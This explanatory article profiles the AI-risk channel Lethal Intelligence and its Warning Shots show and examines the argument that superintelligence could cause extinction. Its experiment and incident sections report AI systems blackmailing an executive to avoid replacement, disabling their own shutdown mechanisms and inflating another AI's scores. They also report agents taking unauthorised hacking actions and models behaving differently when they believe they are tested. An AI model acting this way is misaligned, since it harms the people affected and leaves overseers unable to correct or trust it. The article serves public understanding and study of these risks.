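# Lethal Intelligence: animated explainers arguing that AI is an existential threat

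## What Lethal Intelligence is and what it publishes

Lethal Intelligence is a website and YouTube channel about the danger that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction. Its main work is the Lethal Intelligence Guide, an animated video that introduces the subject to newcomers. The channel's creator also co-hosts *Warning Shots*, a weekly talk show about AI news published by a separate organisation, The AI Risk Network. The AI safety hub AISafety.com lists Lethal Intelligence in its *Media channels* directory, saying that it raises awareness of the "lethal dangers of AGI" through explainer videos and podcasts.

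AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can handle roughly the whole range of mental work that people do. The larger worry is superintelligence, AI that is far better than humans at nearly every mental task, including planning and research. People who write about the danger often treat the two as almost a single event because they expect AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence. AISafety.info's *Intro to AI safety*, a primer for general readers, starts from the premises that human-level AI may arrive soon, that AI can surpass human level, and that superintelligence could follow shortly afterwards. Someone who expects fifty years between the two can accept the rest of the primer and still see time to prepare.

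Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals that its makers, or humanity at large, want it to. Misalignment, which need not involve malice, is a difference between those goals and the ones the system pursues. The worry in the primer is that an AI system could come into conflict with people simply because its goals don't match theirs, and that a system far smarter than its opponents would win.

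An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Such a loss could be a collapse from which nobody could rebuild, or a tyranny that nobody could ever end, even with billions of people still alive. Podcasters in this field tend to say "doom" instead, and "P(doom)" for the probability a person assigns to it, which varies widely from person to person. EBSCO's reference article *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence* reports that experts are divided on both the likelihood and the extent of the risk, and that some think the obstacles to building AGI at all are large.

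Much of the argument that AI will probably kill everyone goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A podcast host, in a transcript posted by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, introduced him as the leader of the institute's AI safety research and the author of influential writings on rationality. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a New York Times bestseller. According to 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026), the two spent decades on research, came to believe that this research would be too little and too late, and turned to persuading the public.

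In *a transcription of the ted talk by eliezer yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky allows that people could work out how to align a superintelligence if they had unlimited time and retries. He fears that a method that worked on weaker systems will fail on one smarter than its makers, and that nobody will then get a second attempt.

Lethal Intelligence is part of the same shift toward addressing the public. Its creator has brought up Yudkowsky's ideas on *Warning Shots*, including an old scenario in which computing hardware ends up covering the planet's surface. This is evidence that Yudkowsky influenced the creator, but it doesn't establish that the Guide follows his argument step by step.

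The channel's name and listing make it fairly plain what it wants viewers to believe, but it is less clear what it wants them to do. The notes to several *Warning Shots* episodes from April 2026 link to a "take action" page of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, and in one of those episodes all three hosts supported making new data centres somewhat harder to build. Another organisation publishes that show, however. The nearest thing to a policy demand attached to the Guide itself is incidental. The podcaster Liron Shapira, a member of PauseAI, usually puts his link to the Guide directly above a link to that group, whose volunteers lobby for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI.

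### The Guide and the short clips

Shapira hosts *Doom Debates*, a podcast on extinction from AI, and his episode notes are the best evidence for when the Guide came out. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Doom Debates* reproduces many of them with their dates. On October 1, 2024, Shapira listed the best arguments for his side and included the Lethal Intelligence website, which he described as a "directory of people who are good at explaining doom". So the site was then sending visitors to other people's explanations, and Shapira did not mention a video.

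He did not mention one in his next several sets of notes either. The omission is most telling on November 4, when he released a fifteen-minute introduction to AI doom and listed further material for beginners. An animated introduction would have fit well in that list, which included a long essay by Connor Leahy and others, Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin", the AISafety.info site and PauseAI. By November 28 he was urging listeners to watch "the Lethal Intelligence video", which he described as a new animated introduction to AI risk. On December 18 he used the full title, Lethal Intelligence Guide, and linked to a single YouTube video.

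The video was therefore most likely released between November 4 and November 28, 2024. However, Shapira may have overlooked it when he wrote the earlier list. Podcasters can also edit their notes long after an episode appears, so November 28 is a good but not certain latest date. The November notes also lack the word "Guide", although it would be odd for the channel to have released two different animated introductions within three weeks.

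In December 2024, Shapira described the Guide as "the ultimate animated video introduction to AI x-risk". In the notes to Doom Debates' *Mike Israetel vs. Liron Shapira* (2025), an episode from May 8, the description was "the ultimate introduction to AI x-risk", with a link to the whole YouTube channel. Doom Debates' *How an AI Doomer Sees The World* has the same wording and link. The channel may have grown beyond one video by then, or Shapira may just have preferred the shorter address. "Ultimate" is promotional language, as Shapira wanted his listeners to watch.

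In the notes, Shapira recommended the Guide as an introduction, alongside organisations that a newcomer might join. His own episodes serve a different audience, often running well past an hour and taking up questions such as whether a language model is equivalent to a Turing machine (an idealised general-purpose computer). Listeners who don't know the basic argument need to learn it elsewhere, and Shapira sent people to the Guide for it. In early October 2024 the Lethal Intelligence website collected other people's explanations, and by the end of November the channel had its own.

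The short clips are much less well documented. On December 11, 2024, Shapira ended an episode about an interview with Aaronson by playing a "Lethal Intelligence Clip" after his final thoughts. The chapter marks in his episode notes put its start at 1:48:48 and the start of the closing segment at 1:51:42, so the clip and any introduction he gave it lasted just under three minutes. He did not identify the clip, but it may well have been an extract from the Guide, since he was still promoting the new animated introduction in the same notes.

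Neither Shapira's notes nor the AISafety.com directory lists the Guide's running time, its parts or chapters, its narrator or its animation method. They also don't list titles or view counts for clips on social media, or the channel's subscriber count.

### Warning Shots

In AI safety, a "warning shot" is an accident or near miss frightening enough to change minds while there is still time to act. In August 2024, in notes that My Podcast Data reproduces, Shapira argued that any reasonable plan must at least prepare for a pause in AI development after a warning shot. The AI Risk Network's *Warning Shots* applies the idea to the weekly news. Its three hosts go through recent AI headlines and ask what each one implies about the larger danger.

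The hosts of *Warning Shots* are John Sherman, Shapira and the channel's creator. Sherman, who runs The AI Risk Network, is a former investigative journalist with Peabody and Emmy awards. According to *Media channels*, his stated aim is to make AI risk "a kitchen table conversation". The three hosts already knew and promoted one another's projects before the show became a regular programme. In August 2024, well before it began, Sherman and Shapira recorded a joint reply to a New York Times column by David Brooks. The next month Shapira reposted a debate from Sherman's earlier podcast, *For Humanity*, and his October 2024 list of good arguments included both that podcast and the Lethal Intelligence website.

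Warning Shots started in the summer of 2025. Episode 33 appeared on Sunday, March 15, 2026, so an unbroken weekly run would put the first episode on August 3, 2025. Later episodes also fit a weekly schedule, with number 40 in the first days of May and number 44 around the end of that month. The show's slogan is "If it's Sunday, it's Warning Shots". The audio version is less regular. Two episodes went up on Tuesday, April 14, and the feed skips from number 40 to number 44, so people who rely on the podcast alone will miss some weeks.

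Episodes between March and early June 2026 ran from 29 to 38 minutes. Most cover five to eight stories, which leaves about four to six minutes for each. In that time the hosts can summarize a story and each react to it, but they can seldom check how reliable a report is. Occasionally a single subject takes up most of an episode, as an unreleased Anthropic model did in April.

The channel covers a wider range of subjects than its name suggests. Besides experiments in which AI systems resist shutdown, the hosts have discussed layoffs, air traffic control, cancer detection, cameras in people's homes and a college football team with an AI coach. Few of these stories bear directly on extinction. The hosts usually make the connection by treating each one as a small step in a general transfer of control from people to machines. Viewers who already accept that picture will find a new illustration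 of it every Sunday, but others will need the Guide, or something like it, for the argument connecting these stories to superintelligence, since an AI football coach is weak evidence on its own.

On the show, Sherman asks the questions that a worried viewer without technical training might ask. In the April episode on Anthropic's model, he pressed the others on what ordinary people should do, and Shapira suggested copying personal data onto a physical drive and keeping a few months of supplies at home. Shapira put his P(doom) at 50% in September 2024, but he is often the calmest person on the show about nearer-term matters. He has defended formal government use of AI agents, arguing that officials already rely on AI tools, and he thinks privacy worries are overblown compared with the technology's usefulness.

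The channel's creator more often discusses where the week's news might lead. When the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would run half of its government operations within two years, Shapira saw little that was new, while the creator was concerned about the decisions such agents would be making a few years later. The creator also likes images and short, quotable lines. After a discussion of Chinese companies copying American models, the creator said "Uncontrolled intelligence doesn't care about passwords," meaning that nationality would stop mattering once AI systems could improve themselves.

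The hosts disagree on air and sometimes leave the disagreement unresolved, as they did in episode 44 over AI's effect on wages. Shapira argued that AI would make workers more productive and so raise average wages, as machinery has done for two centuries. The creator asked how the extra money would reach a person whose work an AI system now does. Sherman gave the example of a hospital that lays off ninety-five of its hundred doctors, who then undercut the pay of the five who remain. Shapira conceded that the gains so far go mainly to people who build the AI infrastructure, such as electricians at data centres, and that wages would offer no comfort once machines could do everything. The show has no regular participant who disputes its central claim, that superintelligence could end in catastrophe. Shapira's own podcast hosts those debates.

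The AI Risk Network publishes written notes with each episode, and these are the fullest record of what the channel's creator has said in public about current events. In March 2026 they were short lists of topics followed by questions for viewers. From April they grew into essays of about a thousand words that mix quotation, paraphrase and the network's own commentary, often without a clear line between them. Direct quotations attributed to the creator are decent evidence of the creator's view, but the moral at the end of an essay is usually the network's. The notes also contain mistakes. One essay describes OpenBSD as a Linux distribution, when it is a separate operating system, and misspells the name of Jaan Tallinn, an investor who backs the grant programme under discussion.

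## The argument from reasoning: misalignment and loss of control

The case that superintelligence would probably kill everyone does not rest on any particular experiment. It is a chain of general claims about intelligence and goals, and most of them are older than today's chatbots. In order, they are:

1. People can build AI that is far better than they are at nearly every mental task.
2. High intelligence does not bring human values with it.
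3. Training does not reliably give an AI the goals its makers chose.
4. Most goals give a capable AI reason to gather resources and to resist shutdown.
5. The first serious failure with such an AI may leave nobody able to correct it.

The conclusion is that people would probably lose control of a superintelligence built with present methods, and then go extinct. Losing control means that they could no longer correct, restrain or switch off the system.

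Yudkowsky and Soares are the main source for the whole chain. The creator of Lethal Intelligence has stated the second premise almost word for word on *Warning Shots*, and the first, fourth and fifth more loosely, but not the third. Those remarks are evidence of the creator's own view, but not of how the Guide presents the case to newcomers.

In an interview about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares told Yascha Mounk that everyone dying is "the most likely outcome" if anyone builds an AI better than the best human at every mental task. This claim is milder than the book's title because it is about likelihood rather than certainty. It also leaves open when anyone will build such an AI.

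A guest on the podcast Clearer Thinking illustrated the danger with a robot that has human-level general intelligence and an order to fetch coffee as fast as possible. Because the order sounds harmless, this section uses the same example to follow the argument, but changes the robot's job to keeping an office supplied with coffee indefinitely.

### Ability and values

In his TED talk, Yudkowsky offered a "wild guess" that AI smarter than humanity is zero to two breakthroughs away, each as big as the transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models. After a Chinese humanoid robot ran a half marathon faster than any human on record, the channel's creator made a similar forecast about robots, arguing that their mechanics now work, their cognition is improving even faster, and robots that can build robots are not decades away.

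The argument depends more on how fast AI could improve itself than on whether it could. On *Warning Shots*, Shapira described the AI companies' aim as a system that gets years ahead overnight because each version improves the next.

He was describing a goal, not a present system. In his own experience, AI assistants now do work for him that used to take a team, so he could start two companies as easily as he could have started one a year earlier. The assistants have made him more productive, but they don't redesign themselves. An overnight leap would mainly shorten the warning time, and the first premise doesn't require one, since researchers could reach superintelligence by ordinary steps.

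The second premise is a version of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. The creator made this argument in April 2026, when the hosts discussed a Florida criminal investigation into OpenAI over a user who had exchanged more than 13,000 messages with ChatGPT about planning a school shooting. The creator did not expect a smarter AI to refuse such requests. According to The AI Risk Network's notes, intelligence "does not automatically produce aligned values", and a more capable system is just better at helping when someone asks it to improve a plan.

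This is a defensible simplification. The creator needs only the weaker claim that something can be intelligent without being decent. The example is also about misuse, in which an AI does what a bad user wants, while the extinction argument is about an AI pursuing something that nobody wanted.

The coffee robot fits the argument better. It may know that the office staff value their savings, which helps it predict what they will do. But this knowledge gives the robot a reason to leave the savings alone only if its own goals give some weight to what the staff want. On Sam Harris's podcast Making Sense, a guest who appears to be Yudkowsky said one of his youthful errors was believing that anything very smart would automatically be nice.

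Some critics think an AI that turns everything into paperclips, the standard illustration, is too stupid to be a superintelligence. A guest who goes by Lumpenspace told Shapira, in *AI superseding humanity is a good*, that such a mind "will not have boring goals". But boredom is a trait that evolved in animals, and a chess program doesn't need it to play better than any human. The objection also offers little comfort, because a superintelligence with interesting goals and no interest in humans could be as deadly as one that makes paperclips. Lumpenspace refused to say that intelligence tends toward morality.

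Mike Israetel, an exercise scientist, made a better objection while debating Shapira in *Dr Mike Israetel returns to debate*. He said that an AI that couldn't revise its desire for paperclips would have less oversight of its own thinking than the prefrontal cortex gives a human. The usual reply is that the AI could change its goal but would choose not to, because it would judge the change by its current goal, and a future self that no longer cared about paperclips would make fewer of them.

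People overrule their cravings for the sake of other things they want. An AI trained on human writing may well have a similar mixture of goals, so Israetel's point weakens the idea that it would have a single fixed obsession, but doesn't settle which goal the AI would act on. Shapira answered that such a powerful engine is always "one steering wheel turn away" from something nobody wanted.

The researcher known as davidad has a more ambitious reason for optimism. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* traces it to two dialogues from January 2026, one of them about whether good is a "natural abstraction", meaning a concept that very different minds would arrive at because the world itself makes it useful. If so, an AI might learn what is good much as it learns what a tree is. Davidad had earlier drawn the opposite lesson from AlphaGo Zero, a program that mastered Go without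 any human values. The hopeful view leaves a gap, because an AI could understand what is good without acting on it, just as a con artist can understand honesty and still deceive people.

### What training puts into a system

Yudkowsky described modern AI systems as "giant, inscrutable matrices of floating-point numbers" that developers nudge toward better performance until they work. Developers train a system by rewarding some outputs and penalizing others, for instance with a thumbs up from a person or a thumbs down from another AI, and keeping whatever internal machinery scores well, rather than writing in its goals directly. Yudkowsky claims that this doesn't produce a mind that still wants nice things once it is smarter than its trainers. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an interview with Soares, similarly describes AI as "grown" rather than "crafted".

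The interview also draws a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who left more descendants, but it gave them a liking for sex rather than a wish to spread their genes. Sex and reproduction went together for most of human history, until contraception let people have sex without having children.

The same could happen to the coffee robot. Suppose its makers reward it whenever the staff rate the coffee highly. It might learn to pursue coffee in the pot, satisfied staff, or high numbers in the ratings file. In an ordinary office all three goals lead to the same behaviour, so the makers could not tell by watching the robot which one it had learned. The behaviour would differ once the robot could edit the file, because a robot pursuing high numbers could then raise them without making coffee.

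The creator came closest to this premise when discussing cameras in people's homes, comparing AI to a child raised with hidden cameras in every room, who learns how people behave when they think nobody is watching and later gets the keys to the economy. That worry concerns what an AI learns from, and it leaves out the step that matters most to Yudkowsky, that even good lessons may fail to carry over.

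An obvious objection is that present models mostly behave well. They help with homework and code, and they usually refuse to help people make bombs. Defenders of the premise answer that it predicts good behaviour in familiar conditions. That reply is logically sound, but if good behaviour can never count against the premise, it's hard to see what could.

One possible solution is interpretability research, which aims to explain what happens inside AI systems. If developers could read a model's goals directly, they would no longer have to infer them from its good behaviour.

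Yudkowsky says flatly that nobody understands how these systems work. If he is right, developers can't yet verify a model's goals, but his premise doesn't depend on so strong a claim. Developers could understand a good deal about a model and still be unable to verify its goals. Even being able to read the robot's goal perfectly wouldn't by itself let them fix it, although developers who could see a bad goal would at least know not to release the robot.

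Others hope that developers can shape goals gradually. No company will go from today's chatbots to superintelligence in one training run, so each new model could be a small step from one that people have already tested and corrected. Yudkowsky replies that an AI smart enough to be dangerous differs meaningfully from its weaker predecessors. The first hundred versions of the coffee robot might have no access to the ratings file, so correcting them would not favor the good goal over the bad one before version 101 gets access. Developers could set a trap with a fake file, much as researchers have tested whether models will resort to blackmail, but the AI may be better than they are at spotting traps.

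### Resources and the off switch

The argument so far does not explain why an AI with strange goals would harm anyone. In his six-minute talk, Yudkowsky moved straight from a smarter mind that "does not want what we want" to one that kills everybody. The missing step is instrumental convergence, the claim that most final goals give an agent reason to seek resources and resist shutdown, because both help with almost anything else. The Clearer Thinking guest who used the coffee robot example said that energy, greater intelligence and knowledge of the environment are useful for whatever goal a system has. He said that, by default, a very intelligent system will disempower other intelligent beings that are in its way.

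The off switch is the easiest case. If an employee reaches for it, the robot has a reason to stop them, because it can't supply coffee when it is off. This reason involves no fear of death or dislike of the employee.

The argument is harder to make for resources, and it depends more on how the goal is worded. A robot that has to bring a single cup of coffee needs very little and would have no use for most of the world's wealth. But a robot that must make sure an office never runs out of coffee always has another risk to cover, such as a bad harvest, a strike at the roaster, or a manager who decides to stop buying coffee. Each risk is a reason to want more money, more storage and more control over other people's decisions. The phrase "most goals" is therefore loose, because the premise is much more convincing for open-ended goals than for small ones that the AI can finish.

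The creator has endorsed only the resource half of the argument. When SoftBank announced data centres that robots would build and run, the creator brought up Yudkowsky's scenario of a planet covered in hardware, which results from unending pressure to optimize rather than anyone's plan. At an event Senator Bernie Sanders held in Washington, a Chinese researcher illustrated the point about malice by saying that people don't hate ants but pave over ant hills when they want to build something.

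In their 2025 debate on Doom Debates, Shapira and Israetel spent about ten minutes on cooperation and AI's dependence on human labour, and more than twenty on whether an AI would keep people around to study. The economic argument that an AI might do better by trading with people rests on comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI can do 100 units of research or 100 of repair, while a person can do 1 of research or 10 of repair. The AI is better at both, but it gives up a whole unit of research for each unit of repair it does, while the person gives up only a tenth of one. Both therefore gain if the person does repairs and the AI gives them, say, half a unit of research for each unit of repair.

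The arithmetic is right, but it compares trading only with leaving each other alone, not with theft. People need land, food and electricity, and an AI that took those could run more machines, each doing 100 units of repair an hour. An AI's dependence on human labour is a better safeguard while it lasts, since an AI that killed the people who run the power stations would soon stop working. That safeguard would end if the creator's forecast of robots that build robots came true.

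Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has proposed a way around the premise. He told Robert Wiblin in October 2025 that he largely agrees doom is the default, but thinks developers could train an AI whose only goal is to let humans correct it. Earlier attempts combined this willingness to be corrected, known as corrigibility, with other goals, which gave the AI reasons to resist. A robot that wanted only to defer to the staff would have no reason to protect the coffee supply from them. But the proposal depends on developers being able to give an AI this goal, and under the third premise they can't. Harms says that essentially no empirical work has tested the proposal, and that there are no benchmarks or training runs.

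### The first failure

Yudkowsky's fifth premise, that people will get no second attempt, depends on the AI winning any conflict. He doesn't claim to know how it would win. He compares the conflict to a chess game between a member of the audience and Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. He can't predict Stockfish's moves, since anyone who could would play as well as it does, but he can predict that it would win. The analogy shows that someone can predict a winner without predicting the moves, but it is weaker support for the claim that the AI would win. Chess players start with equal pieces, whereas an AI might start with no army or factories and a power supply that people could cut off.

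The creator describes the danger less absolutely. Asked to compare the AI boom with the dot-com bubble, the creator said that a crash back then would have meant losing some search engines and online shops, while overbuilding toward a system that can plan, deceive and improve itself risks something "much harder to recover from". The creator also tends to imagine people losing control over years. After praising AI that detects pancreatic cancer early, the creator added, "Tomorrow we're just along for the ride." In this version, the coffee robot takes over the ordering, then the accounts, then the hiring, all without a fight, and by the time the staff want it gone, nobody remembers how to run the office.

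A slow loss of control should leave more time for correction, and many critics expect early failures to be small enough to learn from. 80,000 Hours ends its video on the book with a hopeful comparison to nuclear weapons, which people have so far managed to live with on high alert for decades. But warheads don't look for ways around their safeguards, and people survived nuclear accidents and learned a good deal from them.

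The pseudonymous writer Gwern doubts that people would learn the right lesson from early failures. His example is Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Some people found its behaviour alarming, but in August 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen posted "FREE SYDNEY". Gwern concludes that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", because people can disagree about whether the same failure is a warning or a minor bug. The example shows that people can ignore evidence, but not that they always will. A show called *Warning Shots* therefore can't assume that viewers will see an incident as a warning, which is also a fair reason to make one.

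Davidad also expects some AIs to go rogue, but thinks that large numbers of aligned AIs could contain them. The aligned AIs would use formal proofs to establish trust with one another and form a defensive coalition. He thinks this would be easier for them because they are all good in the same way, while each rogue is "rogue in its own way". Instrumental convergence casts some doubt on this advantage, since rogues with different final goals could still share an interest in defeating the coalition. The plan also requires developers to have succeeded at alignment many times before the first dangerous failure.

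Yudkowsky, by contrast, wants an international coalition to ban large training runs, track sales of the chips used for them and monitor data centres. He thinks its members should be willing to risk a shooting conflict to destroy an unmonitored data centre in a country that hasn't signed. He doesn't expect this to happen. The *Warning Shots* hosts ask for far less in supporting obstacles to new data centres.

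### Which premises the conclusion needs

All five premises contribute, but the third and fifth matter most. If developers could reliably choose an AI's goals, orthogonality would be harmless and might even help, because they could choose deference as easily as any other goal. If people could always recover from a failure, a misaligned superintelligence could do serious damage but wouldn't end the species. Orthogonality implies that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee a good AI, but it doesn't show that a bad one is likely. The argument still works if instrumental convergence holds for fewer than "most goals", provided that developers can't tell which goals are safe.

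The chance that all five premises hold depends heavily on how likely each one is. Someone who thinks each premise is 87% likely, given the ones before it, ends up with about a 50% chance, which matches Shapira's P(doom). At 55% for each, the result is about 5%, which is davidad's figure, even though every premise is more likely than not. Getting to 95% takes about 99% confidence in each premise. Shapira and davidad may not have reached their numbers this way, and a P(doom) may also include the chance that nobody builds superintelligence, or that it causes catastrophe by another route.

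## The argument from events: experiments, incidents and the AI race

*Warning Shots* provides examples for the theoretical case. Its stories usually start with a measurement or an accident, and the channel's creator then says where it could lead. In August 2026 the hosts discussed a finding by the firm HUMAN Security that automated internet traffic grew about eight times faster than human traffic during 2025. The creator predicted that automated traffic would eventually be a thousand times larger than human traffic. The publisher, GuardRailNow, warned in the written notes to that episode, *Anthropic Injected A Thought Into Claude. It Noticed*, that this ratio was the creator's own extrapolation.

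In the same episode, the creator discussed an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers planted a concept in a model's internal activity and asked the model what it noticed. The creator compared the model to a patient on an operating table who can feel the surgeon putting something in. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, noticed the planted concept in about one trial in five, and the researchers called the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent". The comparison makes the result easy to remember, but it makes the ability sound more reliable than it was.

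### Hidden values and blackmail

In August 2025 the show devoted one episode to AIs that pass values to each other and another to AIs that resort to blackmail. Both subjects come from real studies.

In the first, reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it write long lists of numbers that never mentioned owls. They then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on those lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

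The researchers repeated this with a teacher that had become malicious through earlier training on insecure code. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still became malicious. Its advice to one user about a husband was *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, which Live Science used as a headline. The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

The study doesn't support the idea of a contagion between chatbots, which the phrase "passing values to each other" suggests. The student has to train on the teacher's output, and the two have to share a base model, a limit stated in the abstract that Schneier (2025) quoted in *Subliminal Learning in AIs*. Cloud and colleagues also proved, for a simplified case, that if both start from identical internal settings, a small training step on any of the teacher's output never moves the student away from the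 teacher. A student built on a different model isn't drawn toward the teacher in this way. A commenter on the researchers' *Subliminal Learning* post on the forum LessWrong guessed that the method could shift tendencies a model already had but couldn't teach it complex new knowledge.

Even so, the result bears directly on the premise that training doesn't reliably produce the goals developers choose. It also weakens the hope that developers can correct models in small steps. If a company trains a new model on text from its predecessor, the new model could pick up a bad trait that nobody found in the old one, even if the text looked harmless to every reader and passed every filter.

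Anthropic published the blackmail study, *Agentic Misalignment*, in June 2025. Its researchers had 16 models from several companies handle email at a fictional firm. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

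These percentages measure how often models resorted to blackmail in a situation that researchers had built to give them a motive, the means and few alternatives. They do not measure how often such situations arise in real use, where Anthropic knew of no such blackmail at the time. In another version of the experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in under 7% of those in which it said it was a test. Some models may behave worse outside the laboratory than in it, while others may have been acting out a story they recognised.

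However, even rare situations can occur often when there are enough AI agents. If ten million agents were reading office email each day and one in a million came across both a threat to itself and a secret, there would be ten such cases a day. A constructed test can therefore show that developers have failed to remove a behaviour, which is enough to support the third premise, but it can't establish how likely disaster is.

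The creator responded most clearly to this kind of experiment in April 2026. Researchers had put seven leading models in a simulated workplace and told them that another AI was about to be shut down for poor performance. According to The AI Risk Network, all seven schemed to protect it, for example by inflating its scores, although nobody had asked them to. With another AI present, Gemini Flash turned off its own shutdown mechanism in 99% of cases, compared with 2% when it was alone. The creator compared current safety measures to Swiss cheese. Shapira was more cautious, saying that the personality of today's models is of limited use in predicting how later ones will behave.

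The 2% figure fits badly with the usual theory, instrumental convergence, under which an AI has just as much reason to resist shutdown when no other AI is around. A model that protects itself mainly when other AIs are present looks more like it is imitating loyal colleagues in human writing. That would still be dangerous in a system with real access, but developers might need a different remedy.

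### From the laboratory to the world

By the summer of 2026 the hosts could cite real incidents instead of invented office scenarios. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had also taken unauthorised actions. GuardRailNow put the number of unauthorised hacking actions by OpenAI's agents at about 17,600 over five days in July. On the show, the creator said that the legal system is "still calibrated for tools and employees" and that these agents are neither.

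These incidents are better evidence than the blackmail test because there was a real victim outside the company running the agents. The incidents alone don't show whether the agents had acquired a strange new goal or were pursuing an assigned task with too little regard for the rules. Either would support the theoretical argument, since in both cases the system did something its makers didn't want. But the companies could still stop the agents, so the incidents are evidence of misalignment but only of a brief and partial loss of control. The April 2026 episode on Mythos, an unreleased Anthropic model, had already presented the gap between current systems and uncontrollable ones as closing fast.

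Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is a weaker example. In January 2026 it caused an international outcry over harmful content, including sexualized images of real people, some of them minors. In its notes to that month's episode, The AI Risk Network presents the scandal as a sign that today's systems don't reliably follow human values and that nobody can make them do so, and it rejects the idea that this was simple misuse. The notes don't separate the three hosts' views.

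Grok had mostly done what its users asked, however, so the case is poor evidence for misaligned goals. Poor safeguards and the company's own choices explain more of what happened. xAI had offered a "spicy" mode for adult material since the previous August. After the outcry it first restricted image generation to paying customers, and only later blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Since xAI could tighten the limits within weeks, the original problem was largely that it hadn't wanted to. The case is therefore reasonable evidence for another part of the channel's argument, that companies release systems before they are safe because caution loses them customers.

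### Why companies race

A week later the hosts discussed that pressure directly. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had reportedly said they would be willing to slow down or pause if everyone else did too. The AI Risk Network's *They Know This Is Dangerous... And They’re Still Racing* (2026), notes written for all three hosts, treats this as an admission that the people building the technology aren't in control of it.

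Later in the year, when Anthropic raised about $65 billion at a valuation close to a trillion dollars, the creator argued that so high a valuation pushes a company to release products faster and to leave safety until after the next milestone. Sherman added that the AI race has no equivalent of the caution flag in motor racing, which makes all drivers slow down together after an accident.

Game theory explains how two people can both sincerely want to stop and still carry on. In this example, which uses invented numbers, companies A and B can each pause or race. A safe superintelligence is worth 100 points. If both companies make the same choice, they split the points equally, but if only one races, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. A catastrophe leaves both with nothing, and its probability is 10% if both pause, 30% if one races, and 50% if both race. A company that races alone can therefore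 expect 70% of 90, or 63 points. The table lists A's expected points first.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 45, 45 | 7, 63 |
| **A races** | 63, 7 | 25, 25 |

If B pauses, A gets 63 points by racing and 45 by pausing. If B races, A gets 25 by racing and only 7 by pausing. A does better by racing either way, and so does B. They both race and expect 25 points each, although a joint pause would have given each 45. Amodei and Hassabis's reported position is what one would expect from people in this situation, and they need not be hypocrites to hold it.

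The trap depends on the numbers, especially how dangerous the companies think racing is. Suppose both believe that catastrophe is 60% likely if one races and 80% likely if both do. Racing alone is then worth 36 points, less than the 45 from a joint pause. If one company races, the other still does better by racing too (10 points) than by pausing (4 points). But neither has a reason to race first, so they only need to trust each other to pause. If a joint race were 95% likely to end in catastrophe, each company would do better to pause whatever the other did. Even if the other raced, pausing would be worth 4 points and racing only 2.5.

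So persuading the builders that the danger is greater than they think can partly substitute for a treaty. But a company gains nothing by pausing alone if it thinks its rival will destroy everyone anyway.

Verification can help even if nobody changes their mind. Under the original numbers, a company A that cheats on an agreed pause ends up with 25 points instead of 63 if B finds out early enough to start racing again. A then does better by keeping to the pause once the chance of detection is above about 47%. If a treaty also imposes a 10-point penalty, a 38% chance is enough. Inspectors don't have to catch every violation, but they do have to find cheating before it produces a decisive lead.

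Anthropic proposed something similar in June 2026, loosely modeled on arms-control agreements on intermediate-range missiles. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company said the leading laboratories would have to take part and would need a credible way to show they had slowed. The next month, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the world lacks the technical and governance tools for such a slowdown. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

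### States and chips

The same table applies to the United States and China, with a few changes. States can punish companies within their borders, but no court can make both governments keep a promise. Advanced chips offer one way to check whether they are keeping it, because training a leading model takes large numbers of chips, which inspectors can count.

A story from March 2026 suggests how hard it could be to count AI hardware under a treaty. The notes to The AI Risk Network's *The Automation Playbook They Don't Want Workers to Know About* (2026) describe a smuggler who used a hairdryer to peel stickers off racks of Nvidia hardware and got $2.5 billion worth of it past American export controls. The notes list the limits of those controls as a topic but don't separate the hosts' opinions on it. The smuggler's method may matter more for a treaty than the sum, because an inspector who checks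 labels could count every rack and still get the wrong answer.

Inspectors may also misjudge who is using a data centre from its location, since a company in one country can rent computing power in another. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the United States has since November 19, 2026 required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

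Unlike a treaty, an export control slows one side without its consent. It gives the leader more room to be careful, but the leader may use that room to go faster. The lead is also small. Amodei wrote, in a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which is longer than an American lead would allow.

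### Has anyone slowed down alone?

The claim that nobody slows down alone is false if taken literally. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused some training environments while it added monitoring and strengthened the barriers around its models.

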